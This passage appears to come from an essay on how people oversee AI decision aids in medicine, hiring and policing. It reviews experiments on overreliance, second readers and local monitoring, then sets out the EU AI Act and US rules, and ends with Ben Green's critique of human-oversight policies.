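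Language models also have to learn when not to answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites evidence that a model can score well on diagnosis and still answer when it should decline. It proposes testing whether a model can distinguish cases where it should ask for more information from cases it should pass to a clinician. A doctor can act on "I need a blood test result", so it is more useful to her than a refusal.

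### Deciding first and reading twice

People can protect themselves from wrong AI advice by committing to an answer before they see the advice. This may be why wrong advice did less harm in Rainey's experiment than in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, though the two experiments differed in many other ways. Everett's trial directly compared answering before and after seeing the advice, and found no clear difference.

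Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make people resist that advice when it is right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming their own ideas, but had little effect afterwards. If the AI is nearly always right, a hospital that has doctors decide first could lose more correct diagnoses than it saves. Deciding first is easier to justify when the doctor is good at the task and the AI's errors are serious.

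*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think before they got the AI's help, for instance by deciding first. These designs reduced overreliance among the 199 participants, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A software company that judges its designs by customer satisfaction would probably drop the most effective ones.

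A second reader offers more protection if she works without the program. In Taib's experiment, readers working alone missed 29% of the cancers that the program missed, and readers using the program missed 61%. If two readers' mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about 8% of these cancers if neither used the program, about 37% if both did, and about 18% if only one did. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so all three figures are too low, but they show how many more cancers a pair misses when both readers have seen the same wrong advice.

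In the MASAI trial, AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, and having a second person read every examination would undo most of that reduction. A clinic could instead ask a radiologist to read a random sample of examinations without AI. This would rarely help a particular woman, but it would show whether the AI had started to miss cancers that the clinic's radiologists can find.

### What one person can see and what an institution can see

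Most of these aids are meant for a person making a single decision. That person can notice some of the AI's faults if she has evidence that those faults did not affect. The call workers in Allegheny County had the family's records as well as the wrong score, and police in West Fargo looked for evidence besides a face match before seeking charges. Without such evidence, a heat map or a confidence figure only gives her more information about the same calculation.

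A warning that a case is unfamiliar would also help, though it would miss a change that leaves the images looking the same. The decision-maker must also be free to act on what she notices, as Allegheny's workers were. There is less direct evidence about how much time people need. Beck's participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, which suggests that extra time helps only people who have a reason to look again.

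Other faults show up only across many cases. A recruiter can't tell from one application that most of the training résumés came from men, and a nurse couldn't have told from one alert that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. The developer has to disclose who was in the data and what the label measured. Someone with enough cases has to calculate results for the relevant groups. For instance, a doctor using the collapsed-lung detector on an untreated patient needs its AUC for patients without a chest drain, not the overall figure.

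A hospital also needs to test the AI on its own patients, because the developer's figures may not hold there, as Michigan found with the sepsis model. It then needs to collect outcomes and report them to the people who use the AI. A radiologist who never hears about the cancers she missed can't learn when to distrust the AI. But outcomes can mislead if the AI influences who gets tested, so the hospital should also follow some patients the AI rated low-risk.

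### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers many of these needs in its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, policing and medicine. It puts most duties on the companies that provide a system and some on the organisations that use it.

| Need | Who can meet it | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in the data | Developer | Representative data that suit the people and place of use (Article 10) |
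| What the label measured | Developer | Stated assumptions about what the data measure (Article 10) |
| Results for similar people | Developer and institution | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" (Article 13) |
| A local test | Institution | Monitoring in use (Article 26), with no explicit duty to test locally first |
| Warning of unfamiliar cases | Developer | Known circumstances that affect accuracy (Article 13), but no warning for each case |
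| Independent evidence | Decision-maker | Two people to confirm a remote biometric match, with possible exceptions for police (Article 14) |
| Feedback on outcomes | Institution and developer | Data on performance after sale (Article 72) |
| Time and authority to disagree | Institution | Competence, training, authority and support (Article 26), with no mention of time |

Article 15 also requires a system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. An overall figure would satisfy part of this duty while hiding low accuracy for a particular group, so whether users learn about that weakness depends largely on how regulators interpret "when appropriate" in Article 13.

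These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

Article 14 also requires companies to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, but awareness seems to be a weak defence. Physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors, and a warning without an explanation did not lower the ratings Adebayo's participants gave the faulty model.

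US law relies even more on the reader. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. Malcom and Smith note that the Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of the AI it does regulate to make the logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. In Jabbour's 2023 experiment, clinicians could see what the biased models were responding to, but this didn't significantly help them.

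In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies make matters worse, because they let agencies adopt faulty systems on the grounds that a person will catch the mistakes, and that person may be blamed for missing them. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. He thinks the public should then be able to review and approve the plan.

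The strongest evidence against a sweeping version of Green's claim comes from Allegheny County, where workers did depart from wrong scores. Qazi's traffic light also suggests that better design can improve oversight. Both results are the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce, so neither undermines his proposal. It would still be unsafe to drop the human check wherever that evidence is missing. The officer in Reno arrested Jason Killinger despite having his driving licence in front of him, but the software could not take the licence into account at all, and a rule requiring corroboration would have given the officer's superiors a clear reason to stop the arrest.
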